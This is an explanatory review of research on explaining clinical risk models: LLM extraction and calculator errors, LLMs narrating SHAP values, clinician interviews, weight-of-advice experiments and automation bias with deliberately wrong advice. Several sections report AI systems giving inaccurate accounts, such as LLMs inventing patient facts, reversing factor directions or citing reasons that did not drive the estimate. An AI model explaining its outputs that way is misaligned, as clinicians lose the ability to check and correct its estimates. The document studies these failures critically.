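### Errors in reading the record

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a small language model extracted the inputs for 55 medical calculators from patient notes, and ordinary code did the calculations. The system answered 86.7% of 1,100 questions correctly, compared with 69.5% when a fine-tuned version of the same model answered directly. The code still gives a wrong answer if the model extracts the wrong inputs.

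The model extracted 97.5% of the inputs correctly, but a calculator needs about six inputs on average, and one mistake can make the result wrong. Extraction errors caused 80 of the 146 wrong answers. In one case, the note listed atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model didn't infer that the patient had high cholesterol, so the patient's HEART score, which measures risk in people with chest pain, came out as 4 instead of 5.

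The other 66 errors came from the calculators, which GPT-5.5 had written. One searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. People can find such mistakes in open code, but only if they check it.

Language models can also invent facts. A clinician checked 42 of the snippets that McInerney and colleagues' model had paraphrased and found that five were wholly or partly unsupported. One reported a history of sepsis, but the note read "R/O" ("rule out"). Another reported a bleeding colon lesion that the patient no longer had. Clinicians had rated three of the five as useful.

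A similar mistake could affect the 78-year-old. Suppose the latest note contains "no longer misses doses, daughter fills pill box", but the language model writes "Often misses doses". The system gives that snippet a score of 1.1 and estimates a 34% risk. If a correct snippet would have scored −0.7, the average score would be 0.73 and the estimate 22%. The explanation is faithful, because the snippet did raise the estimate, but it is wrong about the patient. A deletion test would only confirm the snippet's effect, so the doctor has to read the note to find the mistake.

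Another problem is that systems often treat a finding as normal when the note doesn't mention it. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested this approach on 1,200 artificial emergency cases and found that it put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. In the alternative system, the language model marks each input as present, absent or unknown, and code works out which scores are still possible. For example, a patient with 2 HEART points and an unknown troponin result (a blood test for heart damage) could end up with 2 to 4 points, which could mean low or moderate risk, so the system asks for the result. This reduced the share of patients placed too low to 0.1%, with about one question per case.

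Those results relied on a simulated clinician who answered correctly whenever the information was available. But information is also missing from real notes. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough to determine the risk category, and the figure for HEART was 13%.

Vera Zúñiga's system also requires an exact quotation for every fact, and code rejects any quotation that isn't in the note. This should prevent many invented facts, but it can't reliably catch a missed negation. For example, if the note says "no longer misses doses", the code would accept "misses doses" as an exact quotation.

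### Putting SHAP values into words

A language model can also explain a risk that another model has already calculated. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) at National Taiwan University Hospital used XGBoost to estimate the risk of death for intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. They gave the results to GPT-4o, which wrote a report interpreting the risk factors and recommending tests and treatment.

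To find out whether the predictor's results improved the reports, they took 120 admissions and varied both the information and the prompt, which produced 1,080 reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each report out of 100, using 25 items on its clinical quality:

| Prompt | Patient's values only | With estimated risk | With risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed instructions | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
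| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Including both the risk and the SHAP values raised the scores by 1.2 to 5.3 points, whereas replacing the simple prompt with the conversation raised them by about 20. Claude's scores had agreed closely with those of six clinicians on 90 earlier reports. But those reports came from all three prompts and differed widely in quality, so the agreement doesn't show that Claude can reliably judge a one-point difference.

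The scores also don't show whether the reports described the SHAP values correctly, and Yeh and colleagues give no separate count of such errors. They suggest that GPT-4o could find important patterns in the patient's values during the conversation without always relying on the SHAP values, so the reasons it gave may not be the ones behind XGBoost's estimate. In a comparison of eight language models, GPT-5 mini scored highest, with 96.0. Its sample report added possible causes and alternative diagnoses for each risk factor. These may help a doctor, but XGBoost didn't use them in its estimate.

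*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts death in patients with acute heart failure from tabular data and coded medical concepts. The language model that explains the estimate also receives the patient's notes and a collection of medical knowledge. Its explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, against 0.558 for SHAP output alone. Because the prediction doesn't use the notes, an explanation based on them can be true of the patient but cite factors that had no effect on the estimate.

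In this design, users can inspect the SHAP values but not the predictor's inner workings or the step that turns the numbers into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured errors in turning SHAP values into words for decisions about loans, jobs and education. They gave five language models the three largest SHAP values for each person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described the direction of a factor's effect 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 71.2% of the time.

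In 86% of these direction errors, the model presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In many of the errors, the model replaced a surprising pattern with a more plausible one. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini reversed its effect in 37 of 39 cases. Some models also invented problems when all three factors were favourable, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

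This could be dangerous in medicine, where a surprising pattern may be the only sign of a flaw. In the pneumonia project that Caruana described, researchers became suspicious because asthma lowered the estimated risk of death. If a narrator reversed the effect, doctors would read that asthma had raised the risk, as they would expect, and the flaw would stay hidden.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) proposes an automatic check in which a program extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. This could catch the reversed asthma effect, but not necessarily an invented cause. Suppose the 78-year-old's table gives 13 points to earlier admissions and 9 to missed doses, and the narrator writes that missed doses were the second-largest factor because fluid is building up in the patient's lungs.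 The sentence could pass because the rank and direction are correct, even though the table contains nothing about fluid.

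## How clinicians read explanations and change their judgement

Three interview studies published in 2026 describe what clinicians do with explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units in Australia about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition is likely to set off the hospital's early-warning system. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about predictions that a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. Wu, Vera and colleagues (*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, 2026) observed and interviewed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. Their study used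 a mock-up that displayed the risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus.

All three teams used prepared cases on a prototype, so the interviews show how clinicians expect to use an explanation, which may differ from how they use one on a busy ward.

### Comparing the estimate with their own view

Clinicians usually compared the estimate with their own opinion. The HIV doctors and nurses looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the CD4 immune cell count, the two laboratory values they always use. One participant would open the explanation only if the estimate disagreed with their impression of the patient. Rahman and colleagues similarly suggest that senior clinicians may look at explanations mainly when the output surprises them, while junior ones may use them to learn. Seven of their 14 participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

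Doctors save time by reading the explanation only when they disagree with the model, but the doctor and the model can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a doctor expects a 78-year-old patient to be at high risk because the patient has missed doses, and the model gives a risk of 34% for the same reason. Neither estimate takes into account the latest note, which records that the patient's daughter now fills a pill box. Because the model's estimate matches the doctor's expectation, the doctor doesn't read the explanation and misses the chance to catch the mistake.

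A single puzzling factor in a model's explanation can lead a clinician to reject its advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes clinicians receiving treatment advice for patients with sepsis. One rejected the advice because they couldn't see why a low value on a kidney test would favour giving fluids over drugs that raise blood pressure. Another switched to fluids after seeing a chart that compared the alternatives. Others accepted part of the advice, such as the treatment but not the dose or the timing. Rejecting advice because of a strange factor can be wise, as it was with asthma in the pneumonia project, but it can also mean ignoring a real pattern that the doctor hasn't come across.

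### Familiar factors as confirmation

Haas and colleagues showed 15 participants three explanations of the same estimate. The first was a bar chart of SHAP values for seven laboratory results. The second was a table of changed results that would have lowered the estimate, and the third was a rule based on only two results. Twelve participants liked the bar chart best.

Ten participants said the chart matched their own clinical experience. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it did. Eleven praised the chart for helping them judge when to trust the predictions, and nine praised the information it gave about accuracy.

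But a SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy. Haas and colleagues built this model from just 173 sets of results and state that it isn't adequate for clinical use. Finding NT-proBNP at the top of the chart is some reassurance that the model relies on a sensible factor, but it doesn't show that the model gives NT-proBNP the right weight or that the estimated risk is close to the true one.

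Familiar factors can also make an explanation useless. Ten participants found the two-result rule too simple or thought it added little, and the internist complained that it contained nothing new. Clinicians seem to want both the factors they expect and something they hadn't thought of.

Rahman and colleagues tested how participants respond to conflicting explanations by showing them the same correct alert with two lists of factors, produced by different methods. In one scenario, the vital sign that had set off the alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second. Most participants weren't bothered by the conflict, because they would examine the patient anyway. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

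This attitude is reasonable if the alert is right, as it always was in these scenarios, but clinicians on a ward don't yet know whether it is. One senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would be a reason to think again, so a plausible explanation of a false alarm might also change that doctor's mind.

### Deciding what to check and what to do

Twelve of the 14 intensive care clinicians saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside information the tool doesn't have. Seven said it could help when they had too much to keep track of, or remind them to make a safety check. Using it as a prompt for review is probably the safest way to use a list of factors, because the doctor checks each one against the patient. One of the German cardiologists, for instance, would use the chart as a reason to look into anaemia or iron deficiency.

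Many clinicians also wanted to know what to do next. "I need something to intervene on," one of the HIV clinicians told Wu and colleagues, adding that they could already see the risk from the patient's viral load. If a patient had a 67% risk of treatment failure and 15% of that came from homelessness, this clinician would ask a social worker to look for housing. Another would focus on transport if it accounted for half of a patient's risk.

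Helping a patient find housing may well be worthwhile, but Wu and colleagues' explanations came from LIME, which can't show whether housing would lower the risk.

The same danger is greater with the table of changed laboratory results, because it looks like a list of targets. Six of Haas and colleagues' participants thought the table could point towards treatments. Others objected that doctors can't change NT-proBNP directly, and that a row with a higher haemoglobin might lead someone to order an unnecessary transfusion. Six participants at first mistook the rows, which show three hypothetical versions of the patient, for one patient at three points in time.

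### Justifying a decision to others

Some clinicians would show explanations to other people. Four of Haas and colleagues' participants could imagine using the bar chart with patients and three with colleagues, although two had doubts about each use. One suggested putting the short rule in a discharge letter to the patient's family doctor. HIV care staff liked the idea of showing patients a graph of what happens to the virus when patients stop taking their medicine.

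An explanation may be more persuasive to people who haven't examined the patient. A junior doctor in Australia worried that such tools become "bargaining chips" between members of a team, because people will trust data in black and white over somebody's intuition. If a nurse senses that the 78-year-old isn't ready to go home, the team could then trust the chart over the nurse, even if the chart leaves out what the nurse noticed.

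The people using the chart may also not fully understand it. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of studies of hospital staff, reports that many participants struggled to interpret explanations, particularly SHAP values and charts. In the German interviews, one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most interviewees found the chart intuitive after the interviewers explained it, but a hospital can't assume that every doctor will receive that explanation.

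### Weight of advice

Interviews can't show how far an explanation moves a doctor's judgement. To measure that, researchers ask for an estimate, show the model's advice and then ask again. They calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor thinks the 78-year-old has a 20% risk of readmission, sees the model's estimate of 34% and changes their own to 27%. The weight of advice is (27 − 20) / (34 − 20), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had stayed at 20% and 1 if the doctor had moved to 34%. A doctor who moved away from the model's estimate, to 15% for example, would have a negative score. Some researchers limit scores to between −1 and 1, as in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision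 Support Systems* (2025), an experiment with dermatologists.

The measure can't be calculated when a doctor's first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero, so researchers have to leave those cases out. If the advice is 34%, a doctor who moves from 33% to 34% scores 1, while one who moves from 6% to 20% scores 0.5, although the second doctor changed their estimate much more.

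In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer patients* (2022), clinicians gave advice an average weight of 0.44 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they believed it came from another clinician.

### A result, a chart and a clinical interpretation

Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, used this measure to compare three ways of displaying a system's advice: the result alone, the result with a SHAP explanation, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. They recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. The clinicians made decisions about patients in short written cases before and after seeing the advice. Each display came with six cases, and the researchers varied the order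 of the displays.

Clinicians also filled in questionnaires about trust, satisfaction with the explanation and usability. These are the average scores. A higher weight of advice means only that clinicians moved closer to the advice, while higher scores in the other rows are more favourable ratings:

| Measure | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
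| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

If the same weights applied to the 78-year-old's doctor, who started at 20%, the final estimate would be 27% with the result alone, 28.5% with SHAP added and 30.2% with the clinical interpretation as well. Clinicians' agreement that the system was unnecessarily complex stayed at about 2 out of 5 across all three displays.

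Adding the clinical interpretation raised the weight of advice about as much as adding SHAP had. However, no group saw the interpretation without SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether clinicians still needed the SHAP chart once they had the interpretation. It also can't separate the effect of clinical language from the effect of having more to read.

The averages hide large differences between clinicians. Senior staff gave the advice a weight of 0.34 when they saw the result alone, but 0.73 with the full explanation. Among clinicians in surgical departments, the weight rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance. Yet their self-reported trust scores rose from 25.1 to 30.9, about as much as everyone else's.

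Across the whole group, Hur and colleagues found that trust, satisfaction and usability were associated with acceptance. But Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said an explanation was and how much it influenced them. A hospital that wants to know how an explanation affects decisions should therefore measure the decisions rather than rely only on a questionnaire.

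Explanations don't always make advice more influential. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems on rapid triage decisions* (2023), 32 physicians each estimated the chances of survival of 59 patients. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. In at least a quarter of the cases, the physician didn't move towards the advice at all. The physicians had a time limit, which may have left them little chance to study the explanations. The task and the explanations also differed from Hur and colleagues', so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

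### Why acceptance is not accuracy

The weight of advice measures acceptance, and accepting advice is good only if the advice is better than the doctor's own judgement. The doctor who moved from 20% to 27% has a weight of 0.5 in both rows of this table:

| Observed risk among similar patients | Error before advice | Error after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 14 points | 7 points |
| 20% | 0 points | 7 points |

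An explanation that persuades doctors to follow bad advice therefore scores just as well as one that persuades them to follow good advice. Hur and colleagues' results show that the clinical interpretation made the advice more persuasive, but they don't show that it improved decisions about blood products. To address this problem, the dermatology experiment also measured how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people kept to their own judgement when the advice was wrong. Both measures require cases with a known answer.

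*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) shows that clinicians can agree with predictions far more often than the predictions are correct. Ten clinicians in Pavia each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients, with predictions of whether the patient needed to be in hospital and three kinds of explanation. Five of the ten predictions each clinician saw were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be. They still agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions overall. At most 50 of those 86 were correct, so they accepted at least 36 wrong ones.

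Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias in this. But a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions could have gone either way. The clinicians also never saw a prediction without an explanation, so the explanations may not be the cause. Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice, with and without explanations, can test this more directly.

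### A specialist reads a language model's reasons

None of the predictors in the three interview studies was a language model. Haas and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used random forests (collections of decision trees), and Rahman and colleagues used an algorithm that works from electronic records. Hur and colleagues based their explanations on SHAP rather than on reasons a model wrote for its own estimate.

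*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* includes a small review by an endocrinologist. Its system, REVEAL, uses a patient's last two notes to predict whether type 2 diabetes is likely. A language model writes ten answers, each with an explanation, and a smaller model scores them. The final prediction is a majority vote among the highest-scoring answers.

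The endocrinologist judged each patient's risk from the same two notes, read REVEAL's explanation and then judged the risk again. The explanation never changed the specialist's judgement. The researchers printed four of the cases:

| Patient | REVEAL | Specialist | Later diagnosis on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity, mother with diabetes | High | High | No |
| High blood pressure and cholesterol | High | High | Yes |
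| Aged 40, slightly raised blood sugar | High | Low | No |
| Severe obesity, normal long-term blood sugar | Low | High | Yes |

In the third case, REVEAL's explanation included asthma, a cough and a decongestant that the patient had been told to stop taking. It also listed a blood sugar result under high blood fats. The specialist questioned the decongestant, called the blood sugar entry inaccurate and agreed only that the risk was increasing. In the fourth case, the explanation played down a body mass index of 55.7, partly because it was not much higher than before. The specialist would have given more weight to the obesity and to the patient's Hispanic ethnicity.

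The specialist was right to keep the original judgement both times. The researchers suggest that the explanations don't unduly influence clinicians, but one senior specialist and a handful of cases are too few to establish that. A junior doctor might have been less sure that a cough was irrelevant. The specialist also gave a category rather than a percentage, so a small shift in either direction would have gone unnoticed. There was also little reason to follow REVEAL, because its AUC on this hospital's patients was only 0.58.

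Doctors will probably respond to language models much as clinicians did to the predictions in the other studies, comparing an estimate with their own view and looking for factors they know, because these habits depend more on the reader than on the system making the prediction. But familiar factors are even weaker evidence when a language model writes the explanation, because it can list the usual risk factors whether or not it used them.

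The effect that Hur and colleagues measured may not be the same size for explanations written by language models. Their clinical interpretation accompanied a calculated chart, but a language model can write equally fluent clinical prose with no calculation behind it. If the wording persuades doctors, rather than the calculation, that prose could persuade them just as much.

However, language models could provide some of what clinicians in these interviews found missing. The HIV staff wanted the estimate to reflect housing, money and family support, which doctors and nurses often record only in notes. One clinician saw "injection drug use" on the screen and wanted to know how old that information was. A system that quoted the sentence from the note and gave its date would let the clinician check.

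## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong estimates

Supporters of explanations hope they help doctors recognise estimates to reject. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians advice that was wrong, usually on purpose.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. They define reliance as how far that thing influences the person's behaviour. A doctor who doubts a readmission model may still follow it at the end of a long shift, and one who trusts it may overrule it for a patient they know well.

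Reliance is warranted when the doctor follows the model where it is right and overrules it where it is wrong. Suppose a model advises whether each of 100 patients needs a nurse's visit after discharge, and its advice is right for 80 of them. These invented numbers show what doctors do before and after the hospital adds explanations:

| | Doctor follows | Doctor overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 patients) | Warranted reliance: 64, then 68 | Under-reliance: 16, then 12 |
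| Model wrong (20 patients) | Over-reliance: 6, then 16 | Warranted overruling: 14, then 4 |

Doctors now follow the model for 84 patients instead of 70, and a questionnaire would probably show that they trust it more. But they make the right decision for only 72 patients, down from 78. The general formula is:

change in correct decisions = r × a − (1 − r) × b

Here *r* is the share of advice that is right, *a* is the rise in how often doctors follow right advice, and *b* is the rise in how often they follow wrong advice. In the example, the net change is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50, or −6 percentage points. If the model were right for 95% of patients, the same explanations would improve decisions by about 2 points on average, even though doctors would now accept 80% of the model's mistakes.

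Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where clinicians follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A doctor who sends a frail patient home because the model didn't flag the patient makes an error of omission. Explanations can hardly prevent such errors if doctors open them only for flagged patients.

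### Four assumptions behind the safety argument

The argument that explanations protect patients from a model's mistakes depends on four assumptions:

1. The explanation names what drove the estimate.
2. When the estimate is wrong, something in the explanation looks wrong.
3. The doctor notices it.
4. The doctor then discounts the estimate by the right amount.

All four conditions must hold for the same patient. If each held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, explanations would lead to the right correction for only 41% of wrong estimates (0.8⁴). The reasons a language model writes often leave out what drove the estimate, but even a completely faithful explanation may not help the doctor.

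### Wrong estimates with sensible explanations

Explanations are better at exposing odd patterns, such as asthma lowering the estimated risk of death, than at exposing errors that leave the listed factors looking sensible. If a model gives every patient twice their true risk, its list of factors for the 78-year-old may still sensibly include heart failure, earlier admissions and missed doses. If the model never received an important note, the doctor would have to notice that something is missing from the list.

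Developers can also accidentally remove the signs that warn clinicians of a wrong estimate. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a system at a Shanghai hospital that recommends insulin doses and lists the ten factors, or pairs of factors, that mattered most, in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. They calculated each contribution with an extension of Shapley values, then added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. Experts had separately picked the factors they considered most influential. With the constraints, the share of these factors that appeared in the system's list rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

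In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had gone up. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next dose, which makes no medical sense. After the change, the explanation showed it raising the dose. But the constraints applied to the explanation, not to the model that calculates the dose. If the model really did respond backwards, the original explanation was a useful warning and the new one hides it. (The original could also have been a calculation error, because the method estimates contributions from samples.)

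### Noticing that a model relies on the wrong thing

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice an obviously wrong explanation. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

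Clinicians first assessed two patients without a model, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were coloured highlights on the X-ray. These are the changes from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
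|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could easily be chance. Explanations may have recovered some of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but recovering all of it would have required about 11 points, which is outside that interval.

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its highlights fell on bones, whose density reveals age, rather than the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

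A list of factors might be clearer than highlights, because it would show "Age 84: +30 points", whereas a clinician who sees coloured collarbones has to work out that the model is using age. But that line may be harder to recognise as a mistake, because pneumonia really is more common in old age. The model gives age far too much weight, and few doctors know how many points it deserves. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that clinicians will use a list to catch errors, but it can't show how often they would miss them.

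He and colleagues tested faulty lists in a small experiment with eight clinicians and ten cases. Without telling the clinicians, they shuffled the contributions among the factors so that the explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. However, the recommended doses hadn't changed, so rejecting a dose because its explanation made no sense could have lowered a clinician's score. The score also combined accuracy with confidence, and losing confidence is a sensible response to a nonsensical list. The experiment shows that a faulty explanation can reduce the benefit of advice, but it doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians recognize wrong recommendations.

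In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues' *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 intensive care doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. In a simulated ward, each examined a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed recommended doses, some deliberately unsafe, with four kinds of explanation. The doctors could then change their decision.

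The doctors' gaze settled on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Each explanation drew an average of 94 of these looks when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors apparently noticed the danger from the recommended dose itself. The doses of the blood pressure drug they finally chose were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones.

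The study had so few doctors that it could easily have missed a real difference. The explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice, so reading them more closely wouldn't have revealed which advice was unsafe. The unsafe doses were also extreme, whereas a readmission risk of 34% doesn't look alarming even if the right figure is 22%. The doctors still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings for each kind didn't match how much they looked at it.

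### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points.

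That figure averages over all six cases. If only the three altered recommendations caused harm, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger for the doctors who read the altered advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

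Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested percentages like those a readmission model produces. Twenty trainee radiologists in Turkey read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an estimated risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Half the time, the estimate contradicted the expert view, usually by about 40 percentage points. This is how often the trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy:

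| Trainees | Estimate agreed with experts | Estimate contradicted experts |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the model described cancers as less risky than they were, early-stage trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, even though they had some doubts about the wrong estimates. Their typical confidence was 4 out of 5 for correct estimates and 3 for wrong ones, while advanced trainees' confidence fell from 5 to 1. Doctors therefore need to know how much to discount an estimate, as well as notice that something is odd.

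Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced ones' from 82.3% to 45.5%. A model that has been right for weeks may similarly lead doctors on a ward to accept its wrong estimates.

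Doctors can also agree with wrong advice by coincidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o showed the doctors possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it generated them but did not show them to the doctors.

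When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who hadn't seen it did so in 38.8%. The assistant's influence might therefore account for only 17 of the 56 points, and even that difference could be chance. The assistant did help overall. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. (Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, is among the researchers' affiliations.)

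### Step-by-step reasons and lists of alternatives

Unlike these experiments, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different explanations from a language model. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some had no help, and the others received output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

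Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But the figures on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 suggest something else:

| Format | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
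|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses (first on the list) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw little or no explanation. The reasoning seemed to protect them only when compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists probably also scored better with the reasoning because GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80% of its diagnoses correct instead of 75%. In cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with little or no explanation, and Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

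Radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasoning was wrong, slightly more often than when both were right. This was good for those patients, but it suggests that the radiologists weren't using the reasoning to test the diagnosis. These cases also show that an error in the explanation doesn't reliably indicate an error in the answer.

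### Discounting by the right amount

Suppose the 78-year-old's doctor reads in the latest note that the patient no longer misses doses, and wants to correct the model's estimate of 34%. The Shapley chart gives missed doses 9 points, so the doctor subtracts 9 and gets 25%. But the 9 points are an average. For a patient with earlier admissions, missed doses add 14 points, so the model's estimate without missed doses is 20%. The doctor has noticed the right problem but still ends up 5 points too high. Ignoring the estimate would discard the part of it that correctly reflects the earlier admissions. It would be better to correct the record and run the model again.

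Nicolson and colleagues studied how well clinicians judge when to rely on a model. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an added explanation that compared parts of the scan with images from the model's training data. The study counted reliance as appropriate if participants relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse.

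| | Alone | With estimate | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate clearly helped participants, but the further gains in accuracy and appropriate reliance after adding an explanation could be due to chance. The model's estimates were off by an average of 9.4 days, and participants would have done better on average by always following them. With explanations, participants relied on the model too little more than twice as often as too much. A hospital that worries only about automation bias could miss this underreliance.

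Individual participants also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more, whereas ratings in the eye-tracking study were a poor guide to behaviour. The task was unusual, because sonographers don't normally judge a fetus's age by eye.

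### What the reviews found

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies of trust in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two. Most of these studies relied on what clinicians said about their trust, so they can't show whether the trust was warranted.

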